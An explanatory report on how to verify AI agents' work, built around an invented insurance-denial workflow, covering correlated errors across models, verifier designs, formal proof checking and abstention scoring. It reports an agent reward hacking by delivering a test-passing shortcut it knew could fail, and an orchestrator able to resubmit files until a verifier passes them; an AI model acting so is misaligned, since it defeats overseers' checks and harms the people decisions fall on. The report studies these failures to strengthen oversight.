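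Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, a co-failure rate of 0.052. A statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.021, and a version that used every pair's correlation predicted 0.023. Seventeen is a small count, so the 95% interval is wide (0.030 to 0.081), but even its lower end is above both predictions. The gap between the observed and predicted rates also grew with the number of models. Chen attributes the gap to questions that every model fails, which pairwise statistics underweight.

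The best single model got 83.6% of these problems right, so perfect selection could have added 11.2 points. But when Chen trained a router to pick the best of 15 models for each question in a different set, it captured only about 9% of the available gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Question format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong (12.7%), though there is some uncertainty because a panel of five models graded the written answers. The likely reason for the difference is that when dozens of models choose from four options, at least one will probably guess right. The insurer's drafter has to write a recommendation and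 its reasons, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models would fail together on that task.

There is also a limit on how far combining models can reduce errors when they answer true-or-false questions. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived it for models that all have the same accuracy α and the same correlation ρ between the hidden scores that determine their errors. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining them, the error rate can't fall below:

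error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. For models that are right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 gives an error floor of 3.5%. At 0.78, the average correlation Chen measured on MATH-500, the floor is 7.3%, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about a quarter of the errors. The same type of statistical model produced Chen's low predictions, so these floors may also be too optimistic.

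Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a field closer to the insurer's in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone.

Part of the problem is that the vote counted weak and strong models equally, and the weakest scored only 57.7%. But the models also tended to make the same mistakes. The average accuracy was about 75%, and a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been unrelated. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Vendor also predicted poorly which models answered alike. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic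 model.

Chen's ceiling applies to systems that have to pick an answer. A verifier that can withhold approval is in a better position, because it can stop a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red, which stopped the trains without anyone first having to work out which program was right.

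The insurer can do something similar by holding back the letter and sending the file to the physician. The patient's leg keeps getting weaker during the delay, but stopping can prevent a wrong denial that no vote among the models would have avoided. This only works if something triggers the stop. When two programs agree on the same wrong result, the signal stays green, and the Colombian results suggest that models will often agree in this way.

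### What if every checker reads the same summary?

Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark concerned a 2014 government resolution that the models had not been given. The 15 models gave one right answer out of 30 across both questions. Adding another model would probably not have helped much, but giving the models a copy of the resolution might have.

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, Chen, and Manrique and colleagues, every model received the same question and material, so the results show the effect of using a different model but not of having better information. The formula for accepted accuracy gives a rough idea of how large the effect of better information could be.

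Return to the 1,000 invented recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose that half of the wrong ones come from a faulty summary and the other half from faulty reasoning by the drafter. The new verifier accepts only 20% of the reasoning errors. But it sees nothing except the summary, so it accepts all of the summary errors. Its overall false acceptance rate is:

F = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60

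This false acceptance rate of 0.60 is the same as in the column with many shared errors, and it gives the same accepted accuracy of 93.4%, but this time the choice of verifier model is not the cause. Even a verifier that caught every reasoning error would still have a false acceptance rate of 0.50, for an accepted accuracy of 94.5%. A verifier more like the drafter, which accepts 30% of errors of both types but reads all 240 pages, has an accepted accuracy of 96.6%.

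On these numbers, the insurer should give the verifier the records before paying for a second vendor. This conclusion depends on the split between summary errors and reasoning errors, which the insurer would have to measure. If almost all errors came from reasoning, the choice of model would matter more.

Access to the pages doesn't help if the verifier reads them through a broken tool. Suppose a scanning program turned the 14 sideways pages into gibberish before any model saw them. A verifier that receives the text of all 240 pages then can't read those 14 any better than the record reader could. To find the physiotherapy notes, it would need the page images, a different scanning program or a way to ask the clinic. If it has none of these, the insurer could follow IEEE's rule for shared tools and test the scanning program on pages whose contents the insurer already knows, including some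 sideways ones.

A verifier's lack of authority can also undo a good check. In the insurer's workflow, a failed file goes back to the orchestrator, which can submit it again. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong file 20% of the time and its verdict varies randomly from one attempt to the next. An orchestrator that submits the same wrong file up to four times will get a pass 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Real verdicts on the same file would probably vary less, so the true figure should be lower. But the orchestrator can still weaken the check by resubmitting files, without overruling anyone, and the physician sees only the final pass.

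IEEE's rule that findings go to developers and managers at the same time would deal with much of this. At the insurer, each failing verdict would go to both the orchestrator and the physician's file, with the verifier's reasons attached. The physician could then tell a pass that came after three fails from a pass on the first attempt.

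## How are verification steps built?

Even if the verifier has the full records and the orchestrator can't interfere, the insurer still has to decide what the verifier does with a file. The main designs differ in what the verifier sees, what it can do and who has to follow its decisions.

| Design | What the verifier sees | What it can do | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a second model | The draft, and often the drafter's sources | Criticise, reject or rewrite the draft | Whoever the builder chooses, sometimes nobody |
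| Parallel answers | The original question, which each model answers separately | Show where the answers differ | Nobody, because the reader decides |
| Check by an ordinary program | Specific parts of the result, such as a date or a piece of code | Apply a fixed rule | Usually the workflow, which stops on a fail |
| Check against guidelines | The steps behind the result, next to the professional rules | Rate how well each step follows the rules | Whoever receives the rating |
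| Check with fresh evidence | The task, the result and the original material | Open files, run tests, look things up | The workflow, if a program turns the evidence into a verdict |

The last column is largely the builder's choice. The same review can stop a letter from going out or end up as a comment that nobody reads.

### Should a second model fix the draft or show the disagreement?

Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft's Copilot, offers the first two designs as alternatives. Microsoft released both in March 2026 to customers in an early-access programme. In Critique mode, GPT plans the research, finds sources and writes a draft, and Claude reviews the draft before the user gets it. According to Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the reviewer checks that the sources are reliable, the answer is complete and every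 key claim has a citation. The reviewer then writes an improved version of the report.

This makes Claude the last author as well as the verifier, and no other model checks the sentences it adds. The post describes the review as strengthening the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", which is hard to reconcile with having the reviewer generate the final text. The review also produces a better report rather than a pass or fail decision, so it is an editing step.

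Microsoft ran its own test of Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in 10 fields that researchers from Perplexity and academia drew from real usage. A judge model, here OpenAI's GPT-5.2, marks each report against criteria for that task. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Microsoft gives this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. Microsoft ran only its own system and took the rivals' scores from the paper.

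The comparison with Researcher's single-model version is more useful for judging what the reviewer adds. Breadth and depth of analysis improved by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58, all statistically significant gains. Factual accuracy matters most for a decision about an operation, but it improved the least of the three. The judge also came from the same company as the drafter, although Microsoft picked the strictest of the three judges in the original paper. An average score also doesn't show how many wrong claims the reviewer let through.

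According to gauravanand, citations improved mainly because the reviewer used existing sources better, not because it covered more of them. A reviewer like that would tidy up the insurer's draft but might not find the 14 sideways pages.

Model Council, the other mode in Microsoft's Researcher, leaves the judgement to the user. GPT and Claude each write a complete report on the same question, and a judge model summarises where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. The user can read both full reports and pick one or combine them. This preserves disagreements that Critique would settle before the user saw them. If one report on the fusion case listed no physiotherapy and the other cited it on page 203, the physician would know to check that page. But if both models made the same error because they worked from the same garbled scan, the summary would show agreement.

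The reader also has to be able to tell which report is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations help people and other raters judge if the models' answers are correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger and further-trained models gave more accurate answers, but their explanations made errors no easier to spot, and sometimes harder. Adding relevant outside information to the explanations helped, while changing their style or adding hedges didn't. *Dual‑Model Researcher* (Berry, 2026), an outside analyst's report, concludes that the output of these modes still needs review and validation.

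### What makes a verdict binding?

Neither of Microsoft's modes can stop a report. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) argues that a check counts as verification only if it can do so. The paper criticizes the common ReAct design, in which one model alternates between writing a thought and calling a tool. That model chooses the strategy, picks each action and decides whether the result is good enough, so nothing outside the loop can reject its work.

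Afoud and Wu set four conditions for verification:

1. The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
2. The verdict is binding. A controller, which is an ordinary program, enforces it.
3. Each verifier checks one level of the work, such as a single step, the plan or the final answer. A rejection therefore shows where the fault came in.
4. The number of retries is limited. When they run out, the system abstains and names the level that failed.

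The fourth condition would stop the insurer's orchestrator from repeatedly resubmitting a file until it happens to pass. After, say, three failures, the physician would get the file with a note that the summary of the records had failed each time.

Each VReAct verifier has two parts. An ordinary program runs first because it uses almost no compute, and then a model handles questions that no program can answer. Afoud and Wu call the programs "gates", although the wider sense of the term also covers steps that wait for a model or a person.

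The evidence for these program checks comes only from a tiny pilot of 47 runs on five questions, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each question required four linked facts. Without verification, the agent never produced an answer and kept searching until it hit a step limit or the provider cut it off. With program checks, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. The second five runs repeated the first five exactly, so the result amounts to correct answers on four of the five questions.

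Even that difference may not come from verification. The checked version also had a rule against repeating the same action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone could have prevented the endless searching. No version gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't test whether binding verdicts catch such errors.

The pilot is more useful for showing what program checks can and can't do. They produced eight of the nine corrections, but they also passed a wrong answer. The agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. It correctly placed the birth in Guadalajara, Mexico. A badly worded second step then returned the wrong person, and the third step built on that mistake and returned James Cook. Each step's answer was the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph, so it passed.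 A check on how the steps fit together might have caught the error, but the pilot didn't include one. The insurer's summary line "no physiotherapy documented" would also pass checks like the pilot's.

The model half of the verifier did poorly, perhaps because it was the same model as the worker. It rejected all five plans, objecting that they did not guarantee things no plan could guarantee. But it caught the agent submitting a placeholder as its answer, which all seven program checks on answers had missed. Afoud and Wu then added a program check for this in three lines of code. They suggest using a model as a judge during development and writing program checks for whatever it repeatedly catches, which seems like good advice for anyone with a limited budget.

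A larger system with binding verdicts is already in commercial use at Isotopes AI. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. Critic agents can veto work, and other agents can't outvote them. The system also fixes the acceptance criteria before the work begins. The company reports intercepting over 90% of errors before users saw them, and an overhead of 38.6% across 522 production sessions. The interception rate depends on how many of the missed errors somebody later found. Agents in this system work from summaries and samples of the data, so a critic with veto power could still pass a bad result if the problem was in data it never requested.

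### What does a computer-checked proof settle?

The strictest program checks are in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question from quantum computing that had been open since the late 2000s.

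PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares each polynomial in the conjecture to a dial wired to many on-off switches, with a reading that always stays between 0 and 1. A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings of the switches. Let v be the variance of the reading and d the largest number of switches that act together in any one term of the polynomial. The conjecture is that some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are. If this is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs.

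PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. An earlier attempt, which he blogged about in 2019, was fallacious. Lean guards against that kind of failure, no matter which model wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

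But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone formalizing the conjecture carelessly lets the minimum influence shrink as the number of switches, n, grows. That version is easy to prove, because the influences always add up to at least v, so at least one must be v/n or more. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the result would imply nothing interesting about quantum computers. A person has to read the statement to catch the mistake, but formal checking is still so valuable because reading the statement is much less work than reading the whole proof.

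People did this work for PSI's proof. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and have since written an exposition of it for experts.

People also have to work out what a theorem means. The proof rules out only a kind of quantum speedup that Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Yet Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that it had killed the "dream of quantum supremacy".

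A proof can also be certified well before anyone understands it. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some of them with Lean certificates, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Mathematicians can accept that for a while, but an insurer that refuses to cover an operation has to give the patient reasons.

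The insurer also has no formal statement to check against, because nobody has defined "medically necessary" in a formal language such as Lean. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that classical program verification assumes the specification is correct. Programs can still check parts of the file, such as whether all 240 pages arrived, whether the guideline is the current edition and whether the physiotherapy dates span six months. But someone has to translate the policy into rules the programs can apply. If that person leaves out the exception for a weakening limb, the program will apply the wrong rule to every patient who needs it.

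### Can professional guidelines serve as the standard?

Medicine has written standards, although they are less exact than a formal statement. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical guidelines to check an AI agent that diagnoses patients. The agent reads a patient's history, requests examinations and settles on a diagnosis. The verifier then looks up a guideline for that diagnosis and, for each step the agent took, asks a model whether the step fits the guideline.

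The model's answer is a probability s between 0 and 1. The verifier converts these probabilities into log-odds and adds them up over the T steps:

S = Σ β^(T − t) × ln(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

A step that fits the guideline raises the total, one that conflicts with the guideline lowers it, and one with s = 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The researchers set β to 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one after it. For example, three steps with invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give a total of 0.25 × 2.20 − 0.5 × 1.39 + 1.39 = 1.24. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known answers, then turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

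Zhang and colleagues tested this on real hospital records for three abdominal diseases. They measured how often the verifier scored a randomly chosen right diagnosis above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The verifier reached 0.63 with no guideline text, 0.76 with a short abstract of the guideline, and 0.86 with the detailed text. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the diagnoses and checked them, so the improvement came entirely from what the verifier could read. This supports giving the insurer's verifier better information before paying for a different model.

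This design can miss a wrong diagnosis because the agent's own diagnosis determines which guideline the verifier looks up, and generally sensible steps can fit the guideline for the wrong disease quite well. When the verifier's judgment is uncertain, it retrieves one more guideline for the diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses, then lowers the score of any step that also fits a competing diagnosis. Using three guidelines from the start raised the result to 0.91, and this extra checking raised it to 0.95.

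The scores also helped choose among several attempts. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, went from 58.9% to 78.3% accuracy when the verifier picked the best of 16 diagnoses, compared with 70.0% for a method that relies on agreement among the attempts. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases with the scores rated the tool's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but this rating doesn't show whether they caught more errors with it.

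Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines can be flawed or outdated. In the insurer's workflow, the searcher might retrieve last year's edition, or the six-month rule without its exception, so the verifier should look up the rules itself instead of using the copy in the file.

Models can also misread clear criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found two main kinds of mistake by leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Sometimes a model treated partial evidence as full compliance, which at the insurer might mean accepting three months of physiotherapy when the policy requires six. At other times it added requirements to the criteria, which might mean demanding a scan that the policy never mentions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient.

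### How does a verifier gather its own evidence?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, combine many of these ideas in one system. It takes an agent's finished work and produces a certificate, which is a verdict together with the evidence for it. Six separate model roles do the work, and an ordinary program coordinates them:

1. One role rewrites the agent's work as a graph of claims, each linked to the claims it relies on. At the insurer, "deny the request" would rest on "the patient has not met the six-month rule", which would rest on "no physiotherapy documented". This happens before any checking, so the evidence can't influence which claims get checked.
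2. Another role lists the requirements that a correct result must meet. It gets only the task and some information about the starting state, not the agent's account or its result. The agent therefore can't shrink the goal to something it has already achieved, such as "the provided tests pass". At the insurer, this role would start from the surgeon's request and the policy, so it could pick up the exception that the orchestrator's plan left out.
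3. A critic attacks the planned checks. It looks for a case in which every check would pass and the claim would still be false, or in which the claim would be true and a check would fail. If an objection survives the allowed rounds of repair, the claim stays unverified.
4. For each requirement, one role proposes a way to check it, a second runs the check and a third audits the outcome. The check might involve running a test, opening a file or doing a calculation. The auditor can order a rerun.
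5. The coordinating program computes the verdict from fixed rules. No model can award a pass.

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered result itself |
| Supported | Every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | No check failed, but at least one requirement could not be settled |
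| Unverified | A check crashed, timed out or failed its audit, or all the evidence comes from the agent's own record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory requirement does not hold |

These rules keep an uncertain check from counting as a pass. Under them, the insurer's gate would return "unverified" when the verifier timed out, instead of letting the draft through. The final verdict depends on the requirements from step 2, so a correct result can pass even if part of the agent's argument was wrong.

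Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task came with five recorded attempts, and on 36 tasks some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The verifier had to pick a successful attempt for each of these 36 tasks, and it did so for 30. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison system, which scores the record of each attempt. That system picked correctly on 24 tasks with the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, and its strongest published version did so on about 28 with a different model. Most of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decided the ranking.

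The margin may be slightly overstated, because a task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place was successful, and five broad verdicts produce ties more easily than fine-grained scores do.

The six misses are informative:

- On two tasks, the system verified a failed attempt because it had checked the result against something the agent itself had produced. In one such case, it compared a recovered database with the agent's own repaired copy.
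- On two tasks, it refuted the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. One program lost for importing a standard module that the instructions hadn't listed.
- On two tasks, it couldn't run the decisive checks. One needed an image-analysis model that wouldn't run in the test environment.

The database error is the same kind of problem as the insurer's, except that it involves the agent's repaired copy instead of the record reader's summary. The fixed rules keep uncertain results from passing, but they can't prevent a confident mistake about what counts as evidence.

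Fresh evidence can also expose weaknesses in the tests. One task asked for fast code to do a standard matrix calculation, and an attempt that used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices got full marks on the benchmark. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the shortcut gave a wrong answer, because rounding wiped out a small number next to a huge one. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the test instead of the task. Few users would enter a matrix with numbers near 10²³, but the agent delivered the shortcut even though its own stress test had already shown a failure.

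The system can also run while an agent is still working and send back whatever it refutes. Sun and colleagues compared the same agent with and without it:

| Test | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (triggering known software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier showed analytically that the answer was wrong, and the agent then corrected it.

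These are large gains, but each task ran only once per version, and the verifier increased the running time roughly tenfold. It could also send the agent back to work when the agent tried to stop. The agent working alone did not get ten times as long, so some of the improvement may come from extra effort. Waiting an hour instead of a few minutes would hardly matter for a spinal fusion, but it would be wasteful for a routine request for missing pages.

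One model also filled every role, and in these three tests the agent used that model too. The system separates information and authority well, but the roles could still share the model's blind spots. Sun and colleagues tried a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, in every role on selected tasks. It fixed some errors, including one in which the weaker model had accepted the agent's wrong ranking of documents as evidence. But it still passed the database that the agent had "repaired".

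### What if checking is harder than solving?

Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more, contrary to the usual assumption. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives some examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose in one sentence a diet that would take years to test.

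*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested language models on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, and found that they were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Using a stronger model to write the draft may cause verifiers to miss more of its errors. *Variation in Verification*, which tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, found that strong models' errors are harder to detect than weak models' errors.

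Verifiers can also reject correct work. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026), open models checked worked solutions to simple linear equations. They wrongly rejected 75.6% to 85.3% of the solutions whose steps were valid but written in an unusual way. Careful checking isn't easy for people either. Marking the steps of the mathematical solutions in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human labour.

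This is a serious objection to assuming that a verifier works, but a verifier can still help without being as good as the solver. The formula for accepted accuracy requires only that it accept a larger share of the right results than of the wrong ones.

A weak verifier can make released results safer, but someone has to deal with everything it holds back. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hypothetical recommendations are right, and a verifier correctly judges 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It accepts 720 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 90% in the full set to 97.3% among those accepted. It also holds back 260 recommendations, 180 of which were right.

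Builders can also make checking easier by changing what the producer has to hand over. Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work, but a computer can then check it mechanically. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that explicit criteria also improved models' verdicts. The insurer could require a page number for every fact in the summary. A verifier could then confirm "physiotherapy from March to September, pages 201 to 214" by reading 14 pages. But "No physiotherapy documented" has no page number, and confirming it means reading all 240 pages. The insurer's wrong denial rests on a claim of that kind, so the slow and expensive check should be used for such claims.

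## How much more does a confident error cost than a flagged doubt?

Suppose the record reader in the invented insurance workflow can't make out pages 201 to 214. It could return "no physiotherapy documented" or "no physiotherapy found, but 14 pages were unreadable". The physician can't tell from either answer whether the patient did the exercises, but the first is likely to do far more harm.

The second line is a flagged doubt. Somebody has to open the 14 pages or phone the clinic, which takes a few minutes, or a few days if the clinic is slow to answer. The first line is a confident error. The drafter, the verifier and the physician all rely on it, so the request is wrongly denied. If the surgeon sends a new request next year, the old denial will be in the record and the next summary may repeat it. Months can pass before an appeal uncovers the 14 pages, and by then the leg may not recover.

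A flag helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If the drafter leaves out the remark about the unreadable pages, the physician sees the same denial as before.

### What do flags save over 10,000 cases?

In this invented example, the workflow prepares 10,000 recommendations, of which 300 are wrong. Each wrong recommendation that goes out costs $10,000 in appeals, late treatment and compensation, while each physician review costs $50. Without flags, all 300 errors go out.

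Suppose the same system flags 1,000 cases, including 240 of the 300 errors. We assume for simplicity that the physicians correct all 240.

| | No flags | 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 97% | 97% |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $50,000 |
| Errors released | 300 | 60 |
| Cost of released errors | $3,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Total cost | $3,000,000 | $650,000 |

A test that only counted right answers would give the two versions the same score. More than three quarters of the flags were unnecessary, but those 760 reviews cost $38,000 in total, less than the cost of four released errors.

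The total cost depends on which cases the system flags, though. If it flagged 1,000 at random, they would include only about 30 of the errors, and the total would be $2.75 million.

On these figures, reviewing every case would be cheaper still, costing $500,000 and releasing no errors. The 9,000 unflagged cases contain one error in every 150, and reviewing 150 cases costs $7,500, less than the $10,000 saved by catching the error. Selective flagging becomes cheaper only when a review costs more than about $67. A real review might well cost more than that, since $50 probably isn't enough to pay a physician to read 240 pages.

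### When is an answer worth the risk?

The general rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters on cheques. Chow published it in 1957 and developed it further in 1970, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. When a character is smudged, the machine can guess it or reject it, for example by leaving it for manual inspection. Chow gave each outcome a cost and chose the action with the lowest expected cost. Chow noted in the 1957 paper that an undetected error usually costs much more than a rejection.

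Let p be the probability that the machine's best answer is right. The expected cost of answering is:

p × (cost of a right answer) + (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong answer)

Rejecting has a fixed cost. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when:

1 − p ≤ (cost of rejecting − cost of a right answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

At the insurer, releasing a correct recommendation costs nothing extra, so the limit is $50 / $10,000, or 0.5%. The workflow should release a recommendation without review only if it is at least 99.5% likely to be correct. At 99%, the expected loss from releasing it is $100, twice the cost of a review.

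Chow's 1957 version also allows different errors to have different costs. Misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. The same applies to the insurer's outputs, again with invented costs and $50 per review:

| Output | Cost if wrong | Flag it when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Request for missing pages | $100 | 50% |
| Average recommendation | $10,000 | 0.5% |
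| Denial for a patient who is losing strength in a leg | $50,000 | 0.1% |

One threshold for all three would either bury the physicians in requests for missing pages or let through denials that need a second look.

In the 1970 paper, Chow worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Rejecting cases removes errors, but it usually also discards some right answers. The first rejections remove the most errors because those cases are the least likely to be right, and each further error takes more rejections to remove. In the insurer's example, roughly one in four of the first 1,000 flagged cases is an error, compared with one in 150 of the other 9,000.

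Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without identifying the individual errors. In effect, the insurer could estimate the number of errors among its unflagged cases by adding up their error probabilities. If 9,000 cases have an average error probability of 0.67%, about 60 of them are wrong. All of this assumes accurate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off without them.

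### Why do models guess instead of abstaining?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of models' confident guessing on the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the guessing persists. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong, and only WildBench gave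 any credit for expressing uncertainty.

Training can directly create the same incentive to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding a model only for correctness can have this effect, and proposes a reward that also penalises confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones.

Accuracy scores can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

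Their remedy is to charge for errors and to put the charge in the question, so that the model can adjust. For a chosen confidence threshold t, the model gains one point for a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, only when the confidence p is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. With a penalty of 9, nine right answers and one wrong one add up to zero, the same as ten abstentions.

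*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this scoring is Chow's rule on a different scale. The insurer's threshold of 99.5% corresponds to a penalty of 199. A right recommendation released without review saves $50, and a wrong one costs $9,950 more than a review would have, or 199 times as much.

Abstaining isn't always useful, even when a model is unsure. If a question has only two possible answers, the better guess is right at least half the time, so a model with a confidence threshold of 50% or less never has reason to abstain. Jiang proved that the same limit holds for systems that learn a yes-or-no rule from examples. Above 50%, the benefit of abstaining depends on what the system has to learn.

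Kalai and colleagues also tested how the choice of scoring affects a simple safeguard. Each of four frontier models from 2025 answered the SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. In the results below, the models did not know how the researchers would score them:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1 with safeguard |
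|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but improved every model's score when errors carried even a mild penalty. A company that picks its drafter from an accuracy leaderboard could easily reject the version that would cost it less.

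Telling the models about the penalty helped only partly. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. Writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" into the drafter's instructions is therefore not enough, although a model reading a patient's file might not do as badly as these models did on SimpleQA, a hard trivia test.

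### What if every mistake has its own price?

No one designing a general benchmark can know how much harm an error will do to a particular user, which is why Kalai and colleagues settle for stated thresholds. Lei, Yang and colleagues tried to estimate the harm instead in *UtilityBench* (October 2026), a benchmark of 15,000 questions. Half have a definite answer and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half have no definite answer, often because they contain a false premise or leave out something essential, and the right response is to refuse or ask for clarification.

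| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −L, a cost specific to the question |
| Refusal when the question has no definite answer | +1 |
| Refusal when the question has an answer | −C |

The last outcome has a price because the user still needs the information and has to get it elsewhere. Lei and colleagues set C to 2 for every question. If a question has an answer, responding earns p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing earns −C, so a model should respond when:

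p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If needless refusals carried no penalty, a model facing an error penalty of 9 should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring. If the penalty for a needless refusal, C, is 2, that threshold drops to 70%. The benchmark's error penalties range from 0.07 to about 105, with a median of 2. With C still at 2, a model should always answer the median question, but it should be about 97% sure before answering the one with the highest penalty.

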